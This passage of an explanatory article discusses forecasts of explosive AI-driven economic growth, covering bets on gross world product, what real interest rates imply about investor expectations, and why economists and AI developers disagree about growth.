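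Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet on whether gross world product or world energy use will rise to more than 130 percent of its previous peak in any year before 2043. Matthew Barnett took the optimistic side of this bet and of another about what AI can do. The blog's author expects to lose the AI bet but is still willing to bet against Barnett on growth.

Interest rates reflect the expectations of far more people. Anyone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If most people expected this, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would rise. The same would happen if they expected AI to kill them, because they would see little point in saving. In the simplest model,

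real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1 percent and θ at one, growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 15 percent implies 16 percent. Ten-year US government bonds that protect against inflation yielded only about 2 percent in 2025, so investors clearly weren't counting on explosive growth.

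Investors could still have thought explosive growth possible. If they see a 10 percent chance that growth will jump to 15 percent five years from now, the ten-year real rate in this model rises by only about half a percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy. Savers who expect a few owners to receive all the gains might even save more, which would lower rates.

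The boom could also slow if people saved less because they expected to be rich, since firms would then find it harder to finance the additional capital in Korinek's extreme scenario. The model doesn't include this effect, which Korinek and colleagues say could substantially raise the return on capital.

### Why the two camps stay apart

The survey is evidence against Cunningham's argument that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Even if every economist became certain of the rapid scenario, the median forecast for 2045–49 would rise by only one percentage point. Karger and colleagues also find that opinions differ more within each group than between groups. The surveyed AI experts' median forecast for the rapid scenario is 5.3 percent, which is closer to the economists' forecast than to Amodei's or Aschenbrenner's.

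Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), written by a sceptic, suggests that the two camps differ in their starting beliefs. For example, an economist might give explosive growth a 1 percent chance and a developer might give it 50 percent. Both then see evidence that is five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one is not. If they reason correctly, the economist's estimate rises to 5 percent and the developer's to 83 percent. The economist would need three pieces of evidence that strong to go above 50 percent.

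An economist may not see new AI abilities as strong evidence of fast growth. Moll and Imas believe that AI capabilities are already exploding, but they expected this to bring only 4 to 5 percent growth. For them, another mathematical proof by AI is about as consistent with slow growth as with fast growth. A developer who thinks that intelligence is the main limit on the economy will see the same proof as a sign that the limit is disappearing.

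Moll and Imas suspect that developers generalise from their own surroundings, where AI has changed work quickly, or are too taken with the mathematics of growth theory. Economists may make a similar mistake in the opposite direction. *Hindustan Times* quotes a prominent economist who is shocked by how few colleagues have tried to talk to Anthropic or OpenAI. On a podcast, a researcher at Epoch AI predicted that economists would call the group's forecast of 10 percent growth by 2035 insanely high and that AI developers would call it insanely low.

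Growth statistics would be better evidence than either side's arguments, but they will take time to arrive. In Korinek's model, nearly all of the difference between the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios appears after 2027. Both camps should expect ordinary growth until then.
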